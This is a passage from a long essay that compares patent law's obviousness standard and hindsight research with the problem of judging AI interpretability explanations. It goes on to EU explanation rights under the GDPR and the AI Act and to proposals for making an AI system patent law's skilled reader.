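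*Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman 2019) found that courts held patents obvious substantially more often after *KSR*, and that the change was larger in trial courts than at the Federal Circuit. According to Mandel, both had moved back towards their earlier results by 2016. Neither finding measures the legal standard directly, because parties tend to settle cases whose outcomes they can predict, so a change in the law also changes which cases reach judgment.

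The European Patent Office usually applies a problem-and-solution method. An examiner picks the closest prior art, works out what the invention achieves beyond it, and restates that achievement as a technical problem. The examiner then asks whether a skilled person facing that problem *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether they could have. The stated problem must not hint at the solution. "Make the shank bend more freely" would break that rule if nobody yet knew that bending helped.

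### Why solutions look obvious afterwards

In both decisions the Supreme Court warned judges about hindsight. A judge who already knows the invention has to imagine the field without it. Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) gave the first experimental evidence of how much hindsight distorts patent decisions.

In an experiment by Mandel, mock jurors read about a field, its prior art and a problem that an inventor was working on. Some of them also read one extra sentence that revealed the invention. Mandel adapted the problems from real patents that had led to lawsuits. In one, an inventor who wanted to teach baseball pitching without a coach marked the finger positions on the ball. In another, an inventor who wanted a salty fishing lure mixed salt into the plastic. Mandel reports that the extra sentence roughly doubled the share of jurors who thought the solution obvious.

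| Invention | Jurors who had not seen the solution | Jurors who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball (two studies combined) | 34% said obvious | 71% said obvious |
| Salted fishing lure | 23% said obvious | 54% said obvious |

If the sentence had made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Mandel also tested the law's remedies. Warning jurors about hindsight, taking them through the *Graham* steps, and taking them through the Federal Circuit's suggestion test all failed to reduce the effect significantly. The 2006 study found that evidence of objective indicators did not correct it either.

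Critics reasonably object that jurors who had not seen the invention faced a harder question, because they had to say whether *a* solution would be obvious, while the others judged one particular solution. Critics also object that the jurors had no skill in the field, so hearing the answer may have helped them see what a skilled person would have seen anyway.

To test this, two critics ran a similar survey about designing a better toothbrush. Of the respondents who had not seen the solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had. Two other groups saw four possible solutions and knew that only one was real, but not which. The real solution was called obvious by 38% of one group and 58% of the other, whose members first had to write down an idea of their own. The critics thought this last group had approached the problem most like skilled people, and they stressed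 that its result was statistically indistinguishable from 70%. But 58% is even closer to 48%, and with about 50 people per group the survey could not have distinguished it from either figure, so the result is weak evidence that hindsight helps.

The critics are right, however, that nobody knows what the correct percentage was. Mandel showed that seeing the answer changes people's judgment, but nobody can rerun history to find out whether ordinary inventors would have thought of marking a baseball. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can ask readers to predict what a model will do, run the model, and count the correct predictions.

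### What a reader could already predict about Haiku

The *Graham* steps carry over to the Dallas finding fairly easily. The prior art is what the field knew just before publication about Haiku, similar models and the subject matter of the prompt. The reader has a stated level of skill. The difference is what this reader can predict only with the explanation.

Anyone who knows the capital of Texas can predict that Haiku will answer "Austin", so that prediction does not count in the explanation's favour. We should judge the explanation on harder predictions, such as the result of swapping Texas for California inside the model, which a reader who suspected memorisation would have got wrong.

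Reviewers could just as easily make the mistake that the Supreme Court corrected in *KSR*. Suppose a later paper reports that Haiku finds a country's currency in two steps when the prompt names only a city. A reviewer should not need an earlier paper that predicts exactly this before calling it expected, because a reader of ordinary creativity who knew about the Dallas finding would have thought of it. A reader with good AI tools might have predicted much more.

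But the reasoning in *KSR* about trying a limited number of options applies poorly to scientific explanations. A skilled reader in early 2025 could easily have listed memorisation and two-step reasoning as the leading explanations of "Austin". Such a short list counts against an inventor in patent law, because anyone could have worked through it, but working through it can be the whole contribution of a scientific study. A reader who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely learns a lot from an experiment that distinguishes them, even though neither result would have been a surprise.

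Objective indicators have rough counterparts in interpretability too. If several well-equipped teams had failed to explain a behaviour, that would be good evidence that a successful explanation was not predictable. As with the sprayer, the date of the failures matters, because failures from before anyone had transcoders are little evidence of what was predictable afterwards. Citation counts, the closest counterpart to sales, would be weaker evidence, because well-known laboratories attract citations whatever they publish.

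### Names chosen after the examples

Hindsight affects interpretability when researchers name a feature only after reading the texts that activate it. People are good at finding a theme in 20 sentences, and once they have found it, it seems to have been obvious from the start.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critic's commentary, describes how this misled researchers who studied the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated one neuron showed a compelling pattern, but when the researchers repeated the search in a different collection of texts, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. The original label described only what the top sentences in the first collection had in common.

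Researchers may also find it hard to see how little a label conveys to others. Mandel cites an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and estimated how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers predicted half the time, but listeners recognised only 3% of the songs. A researcher who has spent a day with a feature labelled "formal disagreement" may likewise not realise that a colleague reading the label would expect the feature to respond to quite different texts.

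Mandel's results suggest that warning researchers about this would not be enough. It would be better to get predictions from people who have not yet seen the answer. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a legal version that the English judge Lord Justice Arnold proposed. Lawyers would first ask an expert witness what people in the field commonly knew. They would then show the expert the prior art and ask which steps it made obvious as solutions to a given problem. The expert would see the patent only after that. The law firm thinks this could significantly reduce hindsight, though it would be difficult to organise. Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* similarly recommends dividing the patent office's obviousness decision into two parts.

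An interpretability team could do the same at little cost:

1. One researcher labels the feature from a first set of texts.
2. A colleague who has seen only the label receives new texts from a different source and writes down which ones should activate the feature.
3. Another colleague makes the same predictions without the label, knowing only what sort of model and texts these are.
4. The team records both sets of predictions, then runs the model.

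The new texts need to come from a different source because the BERT pattern held up within one collection. Some should resemble the original examples but, according to the label, not activate the feature. Otherwise a vague label could score well by covering everything. The colleague without the label provides the baseline. If both colleagues do equally well, the label has added nothing for these texts, however well it fits.

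Lindsey and colleagues took a similar precaution by fixing their labels before intervening, but this would not have shown that a label fitted only the texts they had looked at.

### Simpler methods as baselines

An explanation can do better than an uninformed reader and still be less useful than a simpler method. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and a simple baseline, a linear probe, did better. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless.

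This result seriously weakens the case for using autoencoders as detectors. A company that wants to catch harmful requests has no reason to pay for a dictionary of millions of features if a single weighted sum catches more of them. Researchers who compared an autoencoder only with chance would not have discovered this.

The result is weaker evidence against autoencoders as a source of explanations. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so somebody must already have thought of looking for it. An autoencoder doesn't need labels and may reveal a feature that nobody expected, such as a response to a particular customer's name. A fair test of that ability would be to hide an unusual behaviour in a model and compare how often teams find it with and without the autoencoder. The probe is also a poor explanation, since it can show that the model contains information about harm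 but not whether the model uses it.

AI Frontiers goes much further and calls the returns from a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". The author works on a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons, and the commentary does not discuss the Dallas paper, which had appeared only two months earlier. The commentary's examples are more persuasive than its verdict. One is about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers replaced layers of a trained model with random numbers and found that the maps from one saliency method hardly changed. A map that looks much the same for a scrambled model cannot reveal much about what the trained one learned, even if it highlights exactly what a person would expect.

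In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months finding components that seemed to be involved in a particular task. The components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. A fair baseline for such a study would be what the same team could have learned in those months by testing the model's behaviour directly.

### A contest with random sampling

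The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has turned this idea into an exact test. Suppose a detector marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0), and let p be the average mark over all inputs of interest. The simplest way to estimate p is to run the model on N random inputs and take the average. The expected squared error of that estimate is

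p(1 − p)/N.

ARC asks whether an estimate derived from the model's structure can be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

A good baseline matters because an estimate of a rare event's probability can have a very small error without reflecting any knowledge of the model. Suppose the model fails on one input in 10,000, so p = 0.0001. Someone who always answers "never" has a squared error of p², or 0.00000001. Random sampling has a lower expected squared error only if the number of samples, N, is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 9,999.

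Even a little knowledge of the mechanism can make an estimate much more accurate. Suppose an explanation correctly shows that failures can occur only on a recognisable tenth of the inputs. A tester could then sample only from that tenth and divide the resulting failure rate by ten. With the same number of samples, N, the expected squared error would fall to about a tenth of its previous value. ARC has the more ambitious aim of deducing the estimate from the network's structure without sampling, but it does not yet have a formal definition of "mechanistic".

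Matching random sampling is harder than it may seem, because ARC wants a method that does so for every possible setting of a network's weights, including settings with no useful structure. The explanation must also be no longer than roughly the size of the network. ARC expects such a method to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure to exploit. This is a research goal, and it is still a conjecture that such explanations exist for every network.

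An obvious way to cheat is to present the correct value of p, already worked out with great effort, as the "explanation". ARC guards against this by fixing the explanation first, then choosing a context at random and asking for an estimate in that context. If there are enough possible contexts, no explanation of the permitted length can list all the answers. Writing down predictions before running the model is the same precaution.

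The reader in ARC's test is an algorithm, and the explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. The test therefore measures what an explanation adds even if nobody understands it. A company could use such an estimate to decide whether a model fails too often, but its engineers might still not know how to fix the failures.

### A real explanation and a sham one

Human readers bring a further complication, because an explanation can improve their predictions for reasons that have nothing to do with its content. Suppose a journal randomly divides skilled readers into three groups and asks them to predict a model's outputs on prompts they have not seen. These figures are invented:

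- Readers with no explanation predict 80% of the outputs correctly.
- Readers with the researchers' explanation predict 90%.
- Readers with a sham explanation predict 88%. It has the same length, style and kind of diagram, but describes a mechanism that the researchers know to be false.

The sham explanation serves a similar purpose to a placebo in a drug trial. Without it, the researchers would report that their explanation improved predictions by 10 percentage points. But 8 of those points also appear with a false explanation, so only 2 depend on the real explanation's specific claims being true. Any explanation may lead readers to think harder about the task or spend longer on it. A sham that mentions geography, for example, might also remind them to consider where a city is.

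The sham needs careful design. If it is absurd, readers will ignore it and score about 80%, which makes the real explanation look better than it is. If it is persuasive but misleading, they may score below 80%, which exaggerates the difference even more. If it includes too much that is true, the real explanation looks worse than it should. When the claim at issue is about the connections between groups of features, a good sham might have the right groups but the wrong connections.

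A difference of 2 points is also hard to measure. With 200 predictions in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +8 points, so the journal could not tell whether the content helped. It would need about 3,800 predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. It would need more if each reader made many predictions, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

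A gain of two percentage points could still be valuable. Readers make 12 mistakes in every 100 predictions with the sham explanation and 10 with the real one, so the real explanation's content removes a sixth of the mistakes. How valuable that is depends heavily on which mistakes it removes. A true account of CLIP's neurons, for example, would help mainly with labelled apples, which might make up a tiny part of the test. The journal should therefore choose a set of unusual prompts before it sees the results, and report the results for those prompts separately. Otherwise, it could always find some on which the explanation did well.

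### Unsurprising explanations

Patent law refuses to protect obvious inventions because the public would have got them anyway, and a patent would make people pay for them. An explanation takes nothing away from anyone, so this reason for excluding the obvious does not apply to explanations. An explanation showing that a medical model recognises a fracture from the break in the bone, as any radiologist would hope, may add little to what readers expected. It could still be faithful and clear, and give a hospital the information it needs, because the model might instead have relied on a mark that one clinic prints on its X-rays.

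Whether an explanation is adequate is a separate question from how much it adds. A journal with limited space may reasonably prefer surprising results, but requiring every explanation to be surprising would encourage researchers to look for odd mechanisms and neglect ordinary ones. Surprising explanations are also more likely to be wrong, other things being equal, because they conflict with what people had reason to believe.

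Reviewers should also be slow to call an explanation unsurprising once they have read it. Two-step reasoning about Dallas seems natural now, but memorisation might have seemed just as natural if the experiment had turned out the other way. Before publication, a journal could check how predictable a result was by describing the experiment to a few researchers without revealing the result, and asking how likely they consider each outcome. If most of them give the actual result a 90% chance, it was largely predictable. If they are evenly divided, the experiment settled a disagreement, even if they all later say they expected the result.

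## Researchers, domain experts, officials and affected people as readers

A hospital that learns how its fracture-detection model works will have to explain it to several groups of people, few of whom study how models work internally. Suppose researchers find that the model responds to a mark one clinic prints on its images, as well as to the fracture itself. At least five people could use that finding, each for a different purpose.

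| Reader | Task | What the explanation must include |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the company that built the model | Repair it | Which internal parts respond to the mark, and what else they do |
| Outside researcher | Check the finding | The features, the intervention settings, and access to the model |
| Radiologist | Decide when to overrule the model | Which X-rays trigger the fault, in medical terms |
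| Official | License or restrict the model | How often the mark changes a diagnosis, and how certain that figure is |
| Patient whose fracture the model missed | Contest the decision | Whether the mark affected her own result |

These readers differ in what they need to know, not only in how expert they are. The patient needs a fact about one X-ray, which the engineer doesn't need in order to repair the model. The official needs a rate, which is little use to the patient. An explanation written for the engineer would therefore not meet the patient's needs even if it were shortened.

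### Roles, knowledge and goals

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sorted people by their role in relation to a machine learning system. Creators build it, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions with its help. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. If a judge consults a model about bail, the judge is both operator and executor, the defendant is the decision-subject, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners on appeal.

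Readers' roles help show where their interests conflict. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may be reluctant to explain this because applicants could use the knowledge to game the system. Choosing a reader therefore also means choosing whose interests the explanation should serve.

But a person's role is a poor guide to what they can follow. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that a doctor and a patient can both be "consumers" of the same medical model. They reject a single scale from novice to expert because it leaves out what people learn from experience. Instead, they distinguish three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from textbooks and long education, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from living and working in a particular place. Each kind can concern machine learning,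 the field the data come from, or the wider social setting.

A radiologist has all three kinds of knowledge about X-rays and perhaps none about machine learning. The patient may have no formal knowledge of either, but she knows, as patent law's skilled person would not, that she broke the same wrist as a child, and that old fracture could explain something the model detected.

Suresh and colleagues treat goals separately from knowledge, since people with very different training can want the same thing. An auditor may want to examine individual cases as closely as a developer does, and an activist may want to run their own tests. Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability systems and their users, and their vocabulary could describe all 58. This shows that the vocabulary is flexible, but not that explanations designed with it work better. Still, the separation of goals from knowledge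 suggests that a description of a skilled reader should include the reader's goals as well as their knowledge, tools, access and time.

### What data scientists and grandmasters did with explanations

Even trained professionals can misread an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using popular explanation tools and surveyed 197. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These older tools show how much each input contributed to a model's predictions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to explanations that use circuits and features. But it is evidence against assuming that a technically trained reader will notice when an explanation is unclear.

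Chess players provide a more encouraging example. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept those that seemed absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions, though practice could explain some of the improvement and four players is a very small group.

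The grandmasters in this study learned from positions and moves, without a diagram of the network or even a name for each concept. An interpretability researcher who plays poor chess could have learned little from the same material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that explanations that are clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in other fields, and vice versa. It recommends testing readers on tasks, such as predicting a model's behaviour, finding the cause of an error or proposing a repair.

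### Helpful-looking descriptions that did not help

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared what experts thought of such descriptions with what the descriptions enabled readers to do. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. They then produced short descriptions of how its play changed during training, such as that it increasingly took on the persona of Napoleon. Some descriptions came from single sparse autoencoder features, some from groups of similar features, and some from another language model that summarised the games.

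Three experts on language models that play Diplomacy rated 54 of these descriptions as helpful (1) or not (0), without knowing where each came from. In a separate test, AI judges saw two passages and had to pick the one from later in training, first without a description and then with one.

| Source of the description | Experts' mean rating for helpfulness | Descriptions that significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy |
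|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a language model | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |

The descriptions that experts liked best were the least useful in the test. Thirty-two volunteers then did the same task, giving 277 responses on 18 descriptions. Only one description from the summaries improved their accuracy. Several from features improved it substantially, and one about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised it by 52 percentage points. But a description about switching to foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because some of the passages contained no foreign languages.

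The test was somewhat ill-suited to the summaries, which described strategies that unfold over a whole game, because a passage of about 250 tokens shows little of one. With only about 15 responses per description, a fall of 28 points could also easily be chance. The features came from one of Google's Gemma models and served as tags for text written by a different model, so this was not a study of mechanistic explanations in the strict sense. The mismatch between ratings and results is still a good reason not to judge an explanation by asking experts whether it looks helpful.

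### Trust without better judgement

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) gave members of the public information from inside a model. Eighty American adults each wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Some saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted traits before talking to it, and the others saw only definitions of the traits.

To predict a trait such as empathy, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote empathetic and unempathetic responses. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction **b** for empathy. The score for a participant's instructions was

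s = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

where **a** is the internal activity at the last token of the instructions. The score measures how far that activity points towards empathy. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that people could compare different traits.

Before seeing any scores, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. Seeing the chart increased participants' trust in the chatbot but did not change how often they revised their instructions.

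The figure of 11 out of 15 is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on the scores being correct. In a check on artificial instructions, the requested strength of a trait explained at least 73% of the variation in scores for empathy, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. A guess on a scale from 0 to 10 may also differ from a rescaled score even if the person has judged the chatbot correctly. The result about trust is more worrying. People trusted the chatbot more after seeing the chart, but that result doesn't show that the chatbot deserved the extra trust.

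Other studies also suggest that trust is easy to raise. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding AI-written text to visual explanations made people trust a model more and feel that they understood it better. In *Show Me How* (2025), novices reported about 11% less understanding than better-informed users but about 3% more trust, which is a tiny difference. One participant explained their trust in the application by saying, "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it." Better-informed users tested the system with follow-up questions.

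An explanation should lead people to trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which participants know enough to engage with an explanation but not enough to check the answer themselves. The model should also make plenty of mistakes, because if it were nearly always right, participants who believed everything would do well.

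Suppose people receive 100 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and may contest any of them. These figures are invented:

| Explanation | Wrong decisions contested | Correct decisions contested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| Reassuring | 5 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| Useful | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 |

With the reassuring explanation, people complain half as much about correct and wrong decisions alike. A company that counted complaints or measured customer satisfaction might prefer it, although it leaves three quarters of the mistakes unchallenged. The useful explanation helps people tell wrong decisions from correct ones.

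### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law already has a standard for explanations to people without technical training. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing too low. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court had to enforce that decision and was unsure what it required.

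According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the administrative court in Vienna held that the customer should receive a minimum of information, including the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score. An expert could recalculate the score from that information, but most customers could not.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, on what a company must tell a person whose credit it assesses automatically. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

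Under this standard, the explanation must be clear to the customer and must describe what the company actually did. These requirements resemble intelligibility and faithfulness. The customer can judge only whether the explanation is clear, so someone with access to the scoring system has to check whether it is accurate.

The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This has some experimental support. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations that gave a single changed value with explanations that gave a range. For a loan decision, the first kind might give €2,400 as an income that would have changed the result, and the second might give any income from €2,400 to €3,100. Compared with a control group, only the ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed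 in practice.

A company can produce such an explanation by rerunning the model with different inputs, without knowing anything about its features or circuits. For a customer who wants a phone, this may well be better than a mechanistic explanation. It is less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Learning that a different postcode would have changed the result doesn't reveal whether the model uses the postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. Examining the model's internals might help answer that.

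A company with millions of customers can't write a separate explanation to suit what each of them knows, so it will presumably write for an imaginary ordinary customer. Under the ruling, someone still has to decide what that customer knows, just as courts have to decide what patent law's skilled person knows. Testing explanations on real customers would be better than guessing what they know.

### Which European duties apply at the end of 2026

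The EU's AI Act adds rules for two kinds of reader. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk AI systems must make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it properly. Providers must also give deployers clear instructions. Under Article 86, people affected by certain decisions based on such systems can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

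Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act are meant to work together. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, explains that the deployer answers the affected person using information the provider must supply under Article 13. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those made without human involvement.

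In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the two articles now have different starting dates.

| Rule | Reader | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to information about automated decisions | The person the decision concerns | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system in the Act's Annex III | Formally applicable since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain |
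| AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products |

Annex III covers uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is unclear when people can use the right in Article 86, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were among those postponed. A company could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. An affected person could reply that lawmakers postponed three sections of the Act by name and left Article 86 alone. The company's argument seems slightly stronger in practice, because a deployer can't yet count on receiving the information it needs to give a good answer. Systems already on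 the market before the new dates may also be exempt, unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them.

The patient with the missed fracture is in a worse position than the phone customer. The hospital's model would probably be high-risk as a medical device, under the rules on regulated products rather than Annex III. The hospital would then be entitled to an explanation under Article 13 from August 2028, but the patient would have no right to one under Article 86.

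Even where Article 86 applies, it is unclear what a person can demand. Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that a Bulgarian court, in a case about the telecoms company Yettel, asked the CJEU whether a consumer is entitled to an explanation or to the algorithm itself, and whether a court can order a company to hand over its source code. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, though it concerned a different law, suggests that the consumer should get an explanation. A court advised by an expert could make much better use of the code than a consumer could.

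### One expert reader, several audiences or an expert check

A journal or regulator could handle these different readers by choosing one expert reader for every explanation, as patent law does. Authors would need to write only one account, and readers could compare accounts from different laboratories by the same standard. An expert is also more likely than a patient to notice that an account is false.

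The main objection to this standard is that it excludes the people who bear the risk. The patient lives with the missed fracture, yet the explanation would count as adequate even if she could learn nothing from it. The exclusion may not be deliberate. Suresh and colleagues observe that many methods name no intended user and end up clearest to the people who build models. Many organisations say they want to give users insight into their systems, but only their own developers use the explanations.

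A defender of the expert standard could answer that few patients read drug trials, but patients are still safer because experts read them. This is a good argument when an official is deciding whether any hospital may use the model, but a much weaker one for a single disputed diagnosis, where the patient may know something the experts don't, such as an old injury. Patents are also a poor precedent because people who can't read a patent can still eventually buy a competitor's version of the invention, while someone who can't read an explanation of their credit score benefits only if somebody who can read it acts on their behalf.

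Separate standards for each audience would meet this objection more directly, and European law has already moved partly in this direction. Each explanation would pass if its own readers could do their task with it. This would cost more, but the bigger problem is that nothing would keep the explanations consistent. Engineers might read about the clinic's mark in their report while patients read in their leaflet that the model uses only the bones. The patients could then pass any test on the leaflet without learning about the mark. A company would also have a strong reason to write such a leaflet, since reassuring explanations easily raise trust.

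The remaining option is to have experts check a full account and require every simpler version to follow from it. The full account would have to be faithful to the model, and experts would need enough access to test whether it is. Each simpler version would have to avoid contradicting the full account or omitting anything its readers need, and those readers would have to be able to do their task with it. Experts can judge the first requirement with some help from the readers, but only tests with real readers can settle the second.

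The CJEU handles trade secrets in a similar way. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The similarity is only partial, because the authority is balancing rights and does not have to check whether the explanation is true of the model. But the approach shows how someone can examine material on behalf of a person who never receives it.

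This option has drawbacks too. If the experts make a mistake, every simpler version will repeat it, and readers who could not follow the full account have little chance of catching the error. People must also trust experts they did not choose, whose competence and independence need to be checked. Experts may leave out something important because it never occurred to them that anyone would need it. The process is also slow, so it would be excessive for a model that recommends films.

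Despite these costs, an expert check seems the best of the three for systems that can seriously harm people. It addresses the main weakness of separate standards, and the tests with real readers largely address the objection that it excludes people. They would address that objection more fully if affected people also helped choose the questions at the start. Patients, for example, might ask about old injuries, which engineers would not think to test. The experts should also include people from the field where the model is used, in this case radiologists.

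For the fracture model, the full account would identify the features that respond to the clinic's mark and report what happens when researchers suppress them. The radiologists' version would list the affected machines and dates. The patient's letter could say in two sentences that the model found no fracture in her X-ray but did find one when the hospital covered the mark. She could ask for a second reading without knowing what a feature is.

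## AI systems as the skilled reader

Having experts check every full account would be slow, and AI systems can already do part of that work. Making such a system the skilled reader goes further, because an explanation would then count as adequate if the system could use it. Patent lawyers have debated a similar step for years, because inventors also work with AI.

In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott (2019), a professor of law and health sciences, argues that AI will make patents steadily harder to get, and may eventually end them in their present form. The argument runs roughly as follows:

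1. The skilled person stands for the average worker in a field, so the standard should change as that worker changes.
2. Workers already use computers to search the literature, analyse data and run simulations, which makes them more knowledgeable and capable.
3. The skilled person should therefore have the tools that these workers commonly use.
4. In some fields, researchers will come to rely on "inventive machines", systems whose contributions would make them inventors if they were human.
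5. The average worker there will then invent things routinely, so the skilled person should be an inventive machine, or somebody using one.
6. These machines will keep improving, perhaps without limit, until every invention is obvious to them.

To carry out the third step, Abbott would add "technologies used by active workers" to the Federal Circuit's five factors for deciding the level of skill. This seems right, because otherwise people could patent things that any colleague with the same software would have produced.

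The sixth step is much weaker. Abbott accepts that an invention could still be non-obvious if somebody had an unusual insight, a better machine than the standard one, or data that others lacked. For everything to be obvious, the commonly used machines would have to match the best machines and the best-informed users. Abbott expects private data to matter less as machines improve, but that forecast does not show that the gap would close.

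### The machine skilled in the art

The fifth step leads to a proposal to replace the human skilled person with a "machine skilled in the art" as the benchmark for obviousness. Kahwaji (2025) describes and rejects this proposal in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*.

Abbott shows how this might work using a real lawsuit between Mobil and Amoco over catalysts for refining petroleum. Mobil's expert thought the skilled person had a bachelor's degree and two to three years' experience, while Amoco's expert thought they had a doctorate and several years. The court settled on a master's degree and two or three years. Abbott then imagines the same dispute at two later dates. At the first, the skilled chemist has an AI system with a database of catalysts from every field, and the new catalyst might be obvious because it closely resembles one used to make ammonia. About ten years later,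 chemists give a system their data and criteria and ask it for a catalyst. The system is now the skilled reader, and the court has to decide which system to use.

Choosing the most popular system would be unfair to people who invent with it, because a system's own inventions are especially likely to be obvious to it. Abbott would prefer to use several popular systems and refuse a patent only if the invention is obvious to all of them. A court could give the systems the problem and the prior art and see whether they produce the invention within a limited time, such as a day. It could also ask experts what would be obvious to the systems, which Abbott considers more practical.

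The second method is appealing because it replaces a guess with an experiment. Mandel's mock jurors could not ignore a solution once they had seen it, whereas a system that has never seen the solution can just try the problem. But somebody has to prove that the system has never seen the solution. Block and Rätz (2021), in *Killed In The Art?*, point out that AI systems change quickly and that it is hard to establish which version existed on the relevant date. If only a later version finds the invention obvious, this may be hindsight. They consider storing dated snapshots of AI systems but doubt that anyone could manage the amount of data. They also reject assuming that today's AI already existed, because inventors could then lose old patents merely because AI had improved.

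The patent law blog Written Description (2018) questioned whether Abbott's test would make decisions more predictable or better. If courts had access to the right systems, the experiment would be more predictable than a judge's intuition. Until then, courts would depend on experts guessing what a machine would find obvious, which could easily be harder than guessing what a person would.

### The human-centred reply

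Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA* ("person having ordinary skill in the art"), treats AI as a tool like any other. If people in an industry widely use it, courts should assume the skilled person would have used it too, and they can do so under the existing test. Abbott wants applicants to disclose when a machine has done an inventor's work, so that the patent office can see how common this is in each field. Romm worries that such disclosures would confuse examiners and lead them to set too high a bar for inventions made with AI.

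Romm and Abbott agree that the skilled person should have whatever AI is in common use, but they disagree about what happens when the AI does most of the inventing. Kahwaji objects more fundamentally, arguing from the bargain between inventors and society that replacing the human reader with a machine would be neither proportionate nor appropriate. Kahwaji would still protect the public with a strict standard that allows patents only for significant inventions.

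Block and Rätz give an example in which it matters whether the skilled person is an engineer with an AI tool or an AI itself. An engineer designing a screw for spinal surgery would not normally study aircraft screws, but an AI search tool could find a useful one. The engineer would then weigh up the tool's suggestion, whereas an AI acting as the skilled person would consider every field from the start.

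The human-centred reply is more persuasive about disclosure than about obviousness. If ordinary software would have produced an invention anyway, the public gains little from a patent on it, whether or not a person could have thought of it. But people learn nothing directly from a specification that only a machine can follow. Using a machine as the skilled reader would also strengthen the double effect Burk and Lemley described, so inventors would get fewer patents and could explain less in each one.

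### What patent offices have decided

In April 2024 the US patent office (USPTO) published its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 15 questions included whether the skilled "person" must be human, how to determine which AI tools are in common use, and whether AI changes how much experimentation is undue under the *Wands* factors. The office took no position. Replies to an earlier consultation had been divided. Some argued that AI makes no difference to the skilled person because machines are not persons, while many expected AI to affect the level of skill.

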